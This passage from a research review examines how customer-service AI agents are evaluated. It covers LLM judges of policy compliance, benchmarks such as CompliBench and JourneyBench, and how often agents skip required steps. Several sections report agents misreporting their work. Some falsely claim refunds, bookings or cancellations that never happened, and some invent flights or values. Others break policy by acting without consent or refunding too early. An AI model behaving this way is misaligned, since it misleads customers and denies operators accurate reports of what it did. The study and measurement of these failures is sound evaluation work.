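Some of the corrupt successes came from faults in the test. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic-economy ticket that the policy does not let the agent cancel or change. GPT-5 refused the cancellation, a change of date and a late purchase of insurance. It then offered a new booking for $186 on the date the customer wanted, and the customer accepted. The simulator put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message as the customer's "yes", so GPT-5 never had a turn to make the booking.

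GPT-5 received full marks because the database was unchanged. If it had made the booking, it would have scored 0, because the database comparison treats any change as an error. Yet the airline's policy allows new bookings, and the task's written criteria forbid only cancelling or changing the old reservation. Cao and colleagues call this conversation arguably the best customer service in their collection. GPT-5 did commit one breach, since it tried to transfer the customer to a human agent after being told not to.

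On the same task, Mistral offered a cancellation that the policy forbids, promised a $100 certificate the customer was not entitled to, and made up a flight. The customer agreed to the cancellation, the conversation ended the same way, and Mistral also received full marks. The final-state check could not distinguish an agent that had correctly refused from one that was about to break the rules.

Cao and colleagues treat these endings inconsistently. They attribute GPT-5's missing booking to the simulator, but they interpret two missing actions by Mistral, including this one, as signs of a systematic failure to act. In both of Mistral's cases, their transcripts show the end marker straight after the customer's final "yes", so Mistral had no chance to act either. Elsewhere, though, they accept that four of Mistral's 14 errors in execution consistency involve such markers.

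A few of the listed errors also cast doubt on the answer key. In one, Mistral is listed as changing a passenger's destination from one New York airport to another, which the policy forbids, yet the conversation earned full marks. Either Mistral only promised the change, or the database that the designers treated as correct included the forbidden change.

These faults do not justify scoring conversations by their results. An evaluator can learn little about an agent's procedure from a conversation that ended before the agent could act, but such a conversation should not count as a success either. Removing these conversations would lower both the number of corrupt successes and the success rate. Even if the simulator caused all 22 errors in execution consistency, 156 errors of other kinds would remain.

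### Later tests with newer models

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents in business software, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. For four systems, grading only the agent's final reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points, compared with also checking the agent's steps and the final records. Because the reply-only grade left out both the steps and the records, the gap doesn't show how much checking the steps adds to checking the final records.

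The closest thing to a replication is *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a healthcare benchmark. Its 47 simulated cases are built from the files of real patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, the agent has to find out which insurer pays for a walker, obtain a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. Each time the agent acts, code checks whether it has the necessary permission, whether it has evidence for what it states, and whether the action is prohibited. A language model translates the agent's requests into commands, but no LLM grades the agent's conduct.

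Fourteen models attempted every case three times, for 1,974 runs. They achieved all the required outcomes in 921 runs and broke at least one rule in 254 of those, or 28%. That is close to the bottom of the range Cao and colleagues found, although the two studies count different things. Vasudevan and colleagues use a definition closer to a skipped step. In 164 of the 254 runs, or about 18% of all successful runs, the agent acted without a permission it needed, most often the patient's consent.

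The share of successful runs that broke a rule varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%, so 36% of its successes were corrupt. The share was 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 40% for Kimi K3, which ranked fourth on outcomes but joint seventh once the rules counted. With only 47 cases, the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the difference between 14% and 40% is probably real.

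Corrupt successes also don't appear to be shortcuts. Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, while those that followed the rules took 56. Harder cases explain some of that difference, but when Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case, the rule-breaking run was still six steps longer on average.

Among successful runs, 28% broke a rule overall, rising from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest. Booking a table for four involves fewer parties and permissions than even the easy cases, so a restaurant agent may break a rule less often than the overall rate. Booking a train, a hotel and a taxi for one trip gives the agent more chances to act before it has what it needs.

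## Can a model judge tell when a rule was broken?

The corrupt-success figures from Cao and colleagues depend on GPT-5's judgments, and TD-Eval's compliance scores depend on GPT-4o's. Missed violations make agents look better than they are, and false alarms make them look worse. Researchers have tested judges by comparing their ratings with people's, and by planting violations in conversations to see whether the judges find them.

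### Agreement with human raters

Acikgoz and colleagues recruited ten people with graduate-level backgrounds in computer science. All ten rated the same five conversations, to measure how well people agree with one another. Nine of them then rated ten further conversations each, with 490 turns in total, for comparison with the judge. The results for policy compliance were as follows:

| | Gwet's AC1 | Randolph's kappa | Identical scores |
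|---|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.64 | 0.58 | 66% |
| TD-Eval's judge with people | 0.56 | 0.50 | 60% |
| LMUnit baseline with people | 0.41 | 0.39 | 51% |

Both statistics measure agreement beyond chance, and have the form

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of identical ratings and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Randolph's kappa assumes that a guessing rater picks each level equally often. With five levels, $p_e$ is 0.2, so a kappa of 0.50 means that $p_o = 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.60$. The last column of the table comes from this calculation.

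Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement from how often the raters used each level:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \pi_k(1-\pi_k).$$

Here $q$ is the number of levels and $\pi_k$ is the average share of ratings at level $k$. If most ratings fall on one level, this $p_e$ is small and AC1 stays high. The better-known Cohen's kappa treats agreement on a very common rating as mostly luck, so it can be close to zero even when two raters nearly always agree. Acikgoz and colleagues avoided kappa because their ratings were very uneven.

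On these figures, the judge agrees with people almost as well as people agree with one another. The comparison is rough because the figure for agreement between people comes from only five conversations, with probably fewer than 30 turns in total.

A bigger problem is that nearly 90% of the scores in the first round were 4 or 5. If people gave 60% of replies a 5, 30% a 4 and 10% a 3, a judge that gave every reply a 5 without reading it would match them 60% of the time. It would have a Randolph's kappa of 0.50 and an AC1 of 0.56, the same as TD-Eval's judge, but a Cohen's kappa of 0.

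The scores from TD-Eval's judge do depend on what it reads, since its average policy scores on MultiWOZ ranged from 3.39 for the weakest agent to 4.42 for the strongest. But the agreement figures don't show whether it detects broken rules. If the 490 turns had a similar spread of ratings, only about 50 of them scored below 4, and Acikgoz and colleagues do not report how often the judge also gave those turns low scores.

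A high rate of raw agreement can be mostly due to chance. Elkoussy and Perez used code to check whether agents' answers were supported by their tools' results, and asked an LLM judge the same question. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 logs. However, the code accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, and two checkers that accepted answers at random at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.09.

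### Repeating the test and swapping the judge

Acikgoz and colleagues also ran the same GPT-4o judge five times on identical replies from three agents, and its average scores barely changed. In another test, they used Llama-3.1-405B and then Claude-3.5-Sonnet as the judge instead. The three judges gave similar average scores and ranked the agents in the same order, although Llama sometimes gave higher scores.

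These tests matter because a developer comparing this month's agent with last month's needs a judge whose scores don't drift. They don't show that the scores are right. All three judges used the same prompt, so a gap in it, such as the booking day missing from the restaurant slot list, could lead all three to make the same mistake in every run. Stable averages can also hide disagreements about individual replies.

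*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote scoring guides to make them clearer, without using any human ratings. On one of its three datasets, the judges then became more consistent with one another but no more accurate, as measured by their agreement with human experts.

### Planted violations

A more direct test is to give the judge conversations that contain known violations. *CompliBench*, by Yang, Yao and colleagues, has 318 such conversations: 85 about airlines, 111 about healthcare and 122 about insurance. On average, each has 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

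Yang and colleagues planted the violations by giving the agent a corrupted rulebook, so that obeying it meant breaking the real one. They started with rules from real companies, had a language model write more, then had it write altered versions that conflict with the originals. In each conversation, they replaced 30% of the steps in a procedure with altered ones, and half the time they also replaced a rule of the form "if the customer asks for a person, transfer the call". A simulated customer steered the conversation towards the altered rules. Another model recorded which rule governed each turn, so the benchmark has a label for every turn without anyone having to read the conversations.

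An altered rule plants a violation only if following it always breaks the original. Yang and colleagues give the example of "provide at most 3 options". Changing this to "provide only 2 options" would not work, because an agent that offers two options obeys both versions. A judge must also distinguish a maximum from a target. If it treats "at most 3" as "exactly 3", it will wrongly flag an agent that suggests two restaurants.

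The judge works from the original rulebook and, on compliant turns, must also name the right rule. A conversation counts as correct only if the judge gets both the rule and the verdict right at every turn. The table gives percentages for healthcare, insurance and airlines, in that order.

| Judge | Compliant turns correct | Violations flagged | Whole conversations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 / 83 / 84 | 57 / 55 / 51 | 18 / 11 / 17 |
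| GPT-5 | 93 / 92 / 92 | 78 / 84 / 81 | 28 / 30 / 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 / 86 / 78 | 90 / 89 / 82 | 39 / 29 / 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92 / 92 / 88 | 95 / 95 / 91 | 57 / 51 / 49 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87 / 89 / 89 | 89 / 87 / 89 | 46 / 39 / 51 |

GPT-4o, which TD-Eval uses as its judge, missed nearly half of the planted violations, while Gemini 3 Pro missed fewer than one in ten.

The last row shows a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that Yang and colleagues trained on 1,400 airline examples. Before training, it flagged only 26% to 32% of the violations. Afterwards it flagged more than GPT-5 in all three domains, including the two it had not trained on. This result is encouraging for a business that wants a cheap judge. However, the training examples came from the same process as the test, so the model may have learned what this kind of planted violation looks like, and real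 agents' mistakes could be different.

Whole-conversation scores make a judge look less accurate than it is on individual turns. A judge that is right on 95% of turns, with its errors spread at random, would get every turn right in only $0.95^{17}$, or about 42%, of 17-turn conversations. A restaurant that wants to know whether the agent asked for the party size doesn't need the judge to be right on all of the other 16 turns.

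The planted violations are also unusually hard to find. Yang and colleagues kept an altered rule only if one LLM judge confirmed that the agent's reply had really changed and a second judge *failed* to notice that the new reply broke the original rule. This removed the violations that a judge would catch most easily, so the miss rates in the table are probably higher than they would be for an agent's ordinary mistakes.

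The selection may also have let in some false labels, because when the second judge found no violation, the violation may have been subtle or there may not have been one. In a sample of 100 altered replies, a human expert agreed with the second judge's verdict on 84. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of those 84 replies the expert and the judge both considered compliant but the benchmark counts as violations.

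### How GPT-5 went wrong

Yang and colleagues read 208 of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns and 256 violations that it missed. The most common error was matching the turn to the wrong rule, which made up 57% of the first group and 70% of the second. This mistake can be harmless. In one conversation, the agent transferred the customer to a person and then said goodbye. GPT-5 correctly found no violation but matched the goodbye to the rule about transfers. The mistake is more serious when an improper reply resembles something another rule allows, because the judge then approves the reply under that rule.

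GPT-5 also invented requirements on turns that followed the policy. In one case, an insurance agent had to read back the exact period for which a customer wanted documents. The customer had said "this year's policy term", and the agent repeated those words. GPT-5 called this a violation because the agent had not given calendar dates. In another case, a customer asked the company to email some documents, and the agent asked for the email address. GPT-5 called this a violation because the agent had not first asked whether the customer preferred email or text message.

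On turns with violations, GPT-5 made the opposite mistake and accepted replies that were close to what the rule required. This accounted for 16% of the missed violations. In one example, the agent had to transfer any customer who wanted compensation for a damaged wheelchair "to a human agent or claims workflow", but it started taking the claim details itself. GPT-5 treated this as a claims workflow, while the benchmark labels it a violation because no transfer took place. GPT-5's reading is defensible, and a company that wants every such customer to speak to a person should say so in the rule.

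### Confirmed alarms and missed violations

The results from Cao and colleagues look better for judges. Besides reviewing the airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged, Cao and colleagues made two other checks:

- When the judge reported an unnecessary or forbidden action, they compared the agent's commands with the task's answer key. An extra command supported 60 of 67 reports of unnecessary actions and 155 of 171 reports of forbidden ones.
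- They read a random sample of 150 reports of other errors and upheld 134.

The confirmation rates are between 89% and 91%, compared with 94% to 95% in the airline review. In some false alarms, the judge treated two phrases with the same meaning, such as "forfeited" and "non-refundable", as different. Comparing commands with the answer key is a weaker check than reading the conversation, because a command missing from the key doesn't necessarily break the policy.

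These figures all measure precision, the share of alarms that are correct. CompliBench's figures for violations measure recall, the share of violations that the judge finds. A judge that flagged only the ten most blatant violations in a thousand conversations would have perfect precision even if it missed many others. So the 90% confirmation rates are compatible with GPT-5 missing about a fifth of violations, as it did in CompliBench. Cao and colleagues' judge also had each task's correct answer, which a business won't have for a new customer's request.

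A model judge can also report many violations that didn't happen. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of policy audits for agents that use tools, two people checked an LLM judge's verdicts on four rules. The judge flagged 159 of 207 cases. It missed few violations, as the reviewers agreed with 44 of its 48 findings of no violation. But they rejected every flag on one rule, which the study classes as critical, and upheld only 18% on another.

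A judge isn't always wrong when it disagrees with people. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) re-examined 124 customer-support answers that both a judge and human annotators had marked as faulty. In 69 of them, the judge had found a real violation that the annotators had missed. The annotators had objected instead to garbled currency symbols, which came from the software they read the answers in. An agreement statistic would count all 69 as agreement, even though the reasons differed.

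### When violations are rare

Precision depends on both the judge and how common violations are. A hypothetical hotel chain's judge might catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 4% of compliant replies, which is close to GPT-5's performance in CompliBench. GPT-5 got about 8% of compliant turns wrong, and more than half of those errors involved choosing the wrong rule, sometimes without flagging a violation.

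The chain runs the judge on 10,000 replies. If 1% break a rule, the judge finds 80 of the 100 violations. It also wrongly flags 4% of the other 9,900 replies, or 396. Only 80 of its 476 flags, or 17%, are correct. The table repeats the calculation for higher violation rates.

| Replies that break a rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 396 | 17% |
| 5% | 400 | 380 | 51% |
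| 20% | 1,600 | 320 | 83% |

The same judge could therefore do well in a study where violations are common and still give the hotel's staff far too many false alarms. In CompliBench, about 22% of turns contain a violation. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the judge found at least one breach in roughly 44% of the successful airline conversations. An agent that handles simple restaurant bookings probably breaks rules much less often.

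Despite its false alarms, the judge can be useful if a person checks the replies it flags. A manager who reviews 476 flagged replies finds 80 violations, compared with about five in 476 replies chosen at random. But a chain that automatically reported all 476 as violations would overstate the true number almost fivefold.

Proving that a judge raises few enough false alarms also takes many correct conversations. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a judge that wrongly flagged none of 100 correct conversations. With a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of conversations were faulty, its precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

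### Confident wording and hidden steps

The way an agent talks can also mislead a judge. Advani tested five judges on τ²-bench conversations in which the agent had either completed the customer's request or wrongly said it had. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and each used five prompts. Advani measured AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real success. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, where random guessing would score 0.5.

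The judges relied on the agent's closing words. Whatever had happened in the conversation, three of the judges rated it 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent wrote something like "your refund has been processed" than when it admitted failure. Removing the closing message raised the judges' best score only from 0.576 to 0.640. Giving the judges the full task description didn't raise any of their scores above 0.640.

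Advani trained a classifier, a much simpler program than a model judge, on the words that appear in real and false successes, and it did better than the judges. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. However, the classifier needs labelled examples from the same kind of business. Its AUROC fell from over 0.8 to below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

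This experiment was about whether the agent completed the task, so its numbers don't apply to rules about procedure, but the same weakness probably exists there too. An agent that writes "I've checked your membership and you qualify for late checkout" sounds as if it followed the policy, even if it never checked.

To catch that agent, the judge must see the log and be instructed to use it. Mohammadi took correct conversations from a simulated support desk and made one change to each, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, so every faulty conversation had a correct twin. Some of these faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged their correct twins exactly as often because the text it read was identical.

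When the same 14-billion-parameter model from 2024 read the whole log and had to check each step, it caught all 50 missing eligibility checks. But it often missed false claims in the agent's replies. In some conversations, Mohammadi had added an invented promise to the final reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", when the log contained no subscription. The model always caught one of the four invented promises, but it caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. When it missed one, it had found all the steps in order and passed the conversation.

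### What makes a judge more reliable

A judge does better with one narrow question at a time. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether research reports and coding agents' logs met single yes-or-no criteria, and compared the answers with carefully checked human labels. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output met and its accuracy on criteria it didn't, so a judge that always says "yes" scores 50%.

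On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0%, while human annotators averaged 90.5%. But when the researchers put four or five criteria into one request, every model they tested this way lost accuracy on these logs, often by ten points or more. TD-Eval puts four criteria in its policy prompt and has the judge give a single score. Splitting the prompt into separate questions, such as "Had the customer given the party size before the agent booked?", would probably improve accuracy.

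The answer scale also affects how well model judges agree with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement was about 20 points higher with yes-or-no answers than with three levels. Some of that gain is automatic, because two labels leave fewer ways to disagree. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, of the numerical scales it tested, 0 to 5 gave the best agreement and 0 to 10 the worst. A business that needs degrees of severity can therefore ask the judge whether the agent broke the rule, and have it rate severity separately on a short scale.

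The judge should also be told which rule to apply, since choosing the wrong one was GPT-5's main error in CompliBench. In a booking system, software can often choose the rule. For example, when the agent sends the command to book a table, the software can have the judge check only the rules for table bookings. If the judge has to choose, it should at least name the rule and quote the words that broke it, so that a manager can quickly spot a false alarm based on a requirement that doesn't exist.

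Code should check anything that can be counted or put in order, because coded checks don't add requirements or pass near misses. In Mohammadi's test, eight coded rules caught every missing eligibility check and raised no false alarms on the correct conversations. They missed all the invented promises because they didn't cover the agent's replies.

Asking the same judge several times helps only a little. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote removed some random errors, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. In Mohammadi's test, three votes tripled the cost and produced no measurable improvement. In most cases where the vote missed an invented promise, all three attempts had missed it. Combining different models may work better. On the coding logs, Peng and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only about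 21% on average. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

Some newer judges can also use tools to examine the evidence. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long computer tasks. GPT-5.5 had a balanced accuracy of 68.6% when it only answered a prompt and 80.9% when it used the coding tool Codex, though the benefit varied between models. A judge checking a hotel's agent could look up a guest's membership instead of relying on what the agent wrote.

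Current models probably find more violations than the models tested in CompliBench, which date from early 2026 or before. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 the policy and full conversations from τ-bench, but asked only whether each conversation had succeeded or failed. A correct answer doesn't show that the judge can find the broken rule.

A restaurant can test a new judge on its own policy by adapting Mohammadi's method. It would take a few hundred conversations that followed the policy and copy each one without the exchange about party size. If the judge flags 90% of the copies and 2% of the originals, it is detecting the skipped step. If it flags nearly all of both, as one small model did in Mohammadi's test, its flags don't show whether the step was skipped.

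## How often and why agents skip required steps

To find out how often agents skip required steps, researchers have to check the steps themselves, because an agent can fail a task without skipping anything. Papers often state that LLMs fail to follow detailed procedures, and *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) supports this with task completion rates. On its set of business procedures from Amazon, two common agent designs completed an average of 27% and 48% of the tasks. Those figures don't show how many of the failures involved a skipped step. Of the errors that Cao and colleagues found in GPT-5's successful airline conversations, only about a third were actions against the policy, and only some of those were missing checks.

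### Four kinds of failure

People who complain that an agent "didn't follow the procedure" may mean any of these failures:

| Failure | Hotel or train example | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a step out | The agent books a room without reading the total price to the guest. | A booking, and no message with the price |
| Doing it too late | The agent buys a train ticket, then asks whether the passenger has a discount card. | Both steps, in the wrong order |
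| Acting on a guess in place of a check | A guest wants a room "for the weekend", and the agent books two nights from Friday without asking. | A complete booking, with details the guest never gave |
| Claiming a step that did not happen | The agent tells a guest it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking contains no such request. | A confirmation message, with no command behind it |

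The quiet-room example comes from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*. The guest would discover the mistake only at check-in.

The failures overlap because a guess or a false claim usually hides a skipped step, but they need different checks. Code that looks only for the name of the booking command will miss the guessed weekend, and a manager who reads only the conversation will miss the false claim about the quiet room.

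Agents seldom skip the main action. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and sorted the failed runs by cause. On average, the agent looked things up but never attempted the required change in only 2.5% of a model's failed runs. In 77.5%, a command or a search failed and the agent did not recover. Because the test mostly grades final records, it provides little evidence about whether agents complete the questions, checks and confirmations that should accompany the main action, which make up most of a booking policy.

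### Correct answers without the checks

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of Amazon's test, which has 2,411 tasks from 12 procedures written by industry experts. (It is unrelated to SOPBench, the customer-service test.) The procedures cover work such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and verifying a business. The best success rate for each procedure ranged from 57% to 100%. Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. This is weak evidence that progress had stalled, because Sonnet is the cheaper line of models.

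These scores depend on the final answer. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) also recorded which commands the agents sent. It ran four open-weight models on 13 of the benchmark's procedures, for a total of 15,475 runs. In one condition, the agent had the whole procedure in its instructions. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the agent to report on each step before releasing the next. A run counted as following the procedure if the agent used at least half of the commands the task required.

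| Model | Whole procedure at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% |

Requiring only half of the expected commands is a lenient threshold. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, GLM 5 followed the whole procedure in 87% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 89%, so even the better models left something out about once in eight or nine runs. These figures are approximate because the benchmark does not list the commands each task needs, and the researchers had to infer some of them. The figures also don't account for the order of the commands, so a run could count as complete even if a step came too late.

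When agents had the whole procedure, they reached the correct answer with fewer than half of the expected commands in 2.1% to 4.5% of runs. Such runs were rare for most procedures, but for the business verification procedure they made up 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers, including 48% for Kimi K2.5. A low average across procedures can therefore hide an agent that routinely skips the checks in one of them.

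### When a detail is missing or a command fails

In ordinary tests, the agent's work mostly goes smoothly. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents JourneyBench, a benchmark that also tests what the agent does when it should stop. It has 703 conversations in online retail, loans and telecommunications, each based on a procedure drawn as a graph. In some conversations the customer supplies everything the agent needs, while in others the customer lacks a required detail or one of the agent's commands fails. A hotel agent would face the same test if a guest wanted to change a booking but could not give the booking reference.

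The score for a conversation is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{correct values in the commands}}{\text{expected values in the commands}} & \text{if the commands match the expected sequence} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent therefore gets no credit for a conversation with a missing, extra or misplaced command. Balaji and colleagues compared an agent that had the entire procedure in its instructions with one that saw only the current step and relied on ordinary code to choose the next. The table gives their average scores, with the whole-procedure agent first.

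| Model | Everything in order | A command fails | A detail is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.51 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.33 / 0.82 | 0.26 / 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.23 / 0.50 | 0.29 / 0.78 | 0.24 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.26 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.33 |

GPT-4o averaged 0.564 across the three domains when given the whole procedure and 0.717 when given one step at a time. The entire difference came from conversations where something went wrong. In the low-scoring conversations, Balaji and colleagues found that the whole-procedure agent often continued without a required detail or after a command failed. Both kinds of agent also made up values. In one case, a customer gave a credit score of 720 and the agent entered 700, the example value in the command's description.

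The comparison favours the step-by-step agent by design, since that agent can use only the current step's commands and cannot jump ahead. The scoring is also harsh, because one harmless extra look-up results in a zero. The simulated customers sometimes supplied a detail they were not supposed to have, which may have lowered the scores in the last column. Even so, GPT-4o's drop from 0.87 to 0.31 is too large to dismiss, and tests using only cooperative customers with complete information would have missed it.

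### A credit offer that never reached the records

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a short procedure in detail. They work for Skilder, which sells software for controlling agents' access to tools. In their scenario, a business customer complains about a service outage. The agent must verify what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines the extension, the agent must offer a 50% service credit. The agent may give a refund of up to $500 only if the customer also declines the credit.

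In the version about the credit, the customer turns down the extension and asks for a refund. Six models were each run on this version five times in each of three set-ups: a single agent with all the tools, a coordinator that passes work to specialist agents, and a single agent that loads the tools for one role at a time. The table counts runs out of 30 for each set-up.

| Set-up | Retrieved the policy | Recorded the credit offer | Refunded too early | Passed |
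|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, all tools | 30 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Coordinator and specialists | 30 | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| One agent, tools by role | 30 | 20 | 0 | 19 |

Every agent retrieved the policy, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain the missing credit offers. With all the tools available, ten runs lacked a recorded credit offer, but only one ended in an early refund, so the agents did not usually skip the offer in order to issue a refund.

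Agents may have made some of the missing offers in words without recording them. When Stettler and colleagues tested the earlier part of the procedure, some models described the extension to the customer but never sent the command that records it. A judge that reads only the messages would miss this error. The company would have no record of the offer, and the next agent to open the file might make it again. The figure of 20 out of 30 runs therefore counts only recorded offers, and the number of runs in which the agent made the offer may be higher.

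A longer version continued until the customer was eligible for a refund. Without a check in code, agents issued refunds too early in 9, 18 and 5 of 30 runs in the three set-ups. Stettler and colleagues added code that blocked refunds until the ticket, the extension and the credit were on record, and no agent issued a refund early after that. With all the tools available, the code blocked a refund in eight runs, and in six of these the agent then completed the procedure correctly.

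### Whether newer models skip fewer steps

On short procedures, stronger models clearly skip required steps less often. Across the three versions of the outage scenario, without any check in code, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 together passed 83 of 90 runs (92%), while the four smaller or cheaper models passed 72 of 180 (40%). All seven failures by the two stronger models came in the set-up with specialist agents. When one agent had all the tools, the two stronger models each passed all 15 runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed one of 15. Thirty successes in 30 runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

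Results on SOPBench are similar. Two mid-2026 models given a rewritten policy had 58 failures on its bank tasks, and none came only from a missing or misplaced check.

In longer procedures, agents can reach the correct result even though they miss required steps or do them out of order. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 40 telephone-support tasks from τ²-bench, running each task four times. Two of the researchers separately worked out from the policy which steps each task required and in what order, such as identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it, and checking afterwards that the fix had worked. In the 79 conversations that reached the correct result, the agent met 86.4% of these requirements, but it met all of them in only 35.4% of those conversations (about 28).

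Later models still have this problem. Claude Opus 5 broke a rule in more than a third of its successful runs on Vasudevan and colleagues' healthcare cases.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because none of these studies used the same step-by-step measurement on models from both 2024 and late 2026. A restaurant that takes bookings with the strongest current models should probably expect few skipped steps. A travel company that arranges a train, a hotel and a taxi in one conversation should expect more, and considerably more if it uses a small model.

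### How small error rates add up

Some of the difference between short and long procedures is arithmetic. If an agent carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it completes all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 97% per step and 12 steps,

$$0.97^{12} \approx 0.69,$$

so nearly a third of the conversations contain a mistake. To complete 95% of such procedures without one, the agent would need to be right about 99.6% of the time on each step.

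Mistakes may not be independent, and the effect can go either way. In the following hypothetical cases, the agent gets 97% of the steps right on average:

- Mistakes cluster in difficult conversations. The agent is perfect in 90% of conversations and gets each step right only 70% of the time in the rest. It completes about 90% of the procedures.
- Mistakes cluster on one rule. The agent always carries out 11 of the steps but remembers the twelfth, say reading back the price, only 64% of the time. It completes 64% of the procedures.

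One mistake can also cause others. For example, an agent that never identifies the guest cannot look up the guest's membership. If the software rejects a premature command, however, the agent has a chance to go back and complete the step it missed.

Whole-task results suggest that failures cluster in certain tasks. In Microsoft's test, GPT-5.4 passed 65% of single runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.02% of tasks, but it did so on 25%. In the telephone-support results, agents completed 86% of individual steps but the full procedure in barely a third of conversations. Independent mistakes would produce this gap if each conversation had about seven requirements, but the number varies by task, so these figures don't test whether mistakes are independent.

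The two hypothetical cases would need different fixes. If the agent forgets to state the price, the hotel could make the booking tool require proof that the guest has heard it. For mistakes in difficult conversations, the hotel would do better to find out what makes those conversations difficult and pass them to a person.

### The number of rules and the length of the conversation

Evidence is mixed on whether agents forget more rules when they have more to remember. In JourneyBench, GPT-4o with the whole procedure in its instructions scored highest in loans (0.65), the domain that required the most commands per conversation (3.7 on average). It scored 0.42 in telecommunications, which required 3.3. Conversation length does not explain the difference either, since retail conversations were the longest, at about 13 turns, and GPT-4o scored 0.62 on them. Neither factor looks sufficient by itself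 to explain the scores, but three domains are too few to separate their effects.

The kind of rule seems to matter more than the number of rules. Kang and colleagues classified the requirements in τ²-bench's policies. Nearly all those in retail and telephone support concern procedure, such as identifying the customer or asking for confirmation. But 54% of the telephone-support requirements belong to an ordered sequence, compared with 3.6% in retail and 4.7% in airlines. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on 60% of the retail tasks, 46% of the airline tasks and 19% of the telephone tasks. The domains also differ in many other ways, and telephone customers have to carry out some of the steps themselves. Still, the pattern suggests that the number of rules is not the main problem.

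### Talking and working at the same time

A booking agent has to keep up a polite conversation while it works. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, measured how this affects reasoning. They wrote 800 travel problems, such as finding the last train that arrives before sunset or the price of a hotel stay for five people. Eight models attempted each problem twice with the same data, once as a stand-alone exercise and once as the customer's latest question in a booking conversation.

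Seven of the eight models scored roughly 0.87 to 0.97 out of 1 on the exercises. Scores fell substantially in the conversations, most of all for small models but also significantly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time:

- Merging the customer's messages into one raised the scores, and adding a few earlier messages to the stand-alone exercise lowered them. This was the clearest effect.
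- Removing the tools and their descriptions often helped.
- Telling the model to act as a friendly travel assistant hurt about half of the models, even in the stand-alone exercise.
- Removing the rules and tools for domains that the problem did not need helped some models and hurt others, which is more evidence against a simple effect of the number of rules.

The models' instructions included a recommendation limit, which required the agent to ask for more details instead of offering to book if a search returned too many restaurants, hotels or trains. The experiment shows that conversation makes reasoning worse, but it only suggests that conversation makes agents skip steps, because it did not score compliance with this rule.

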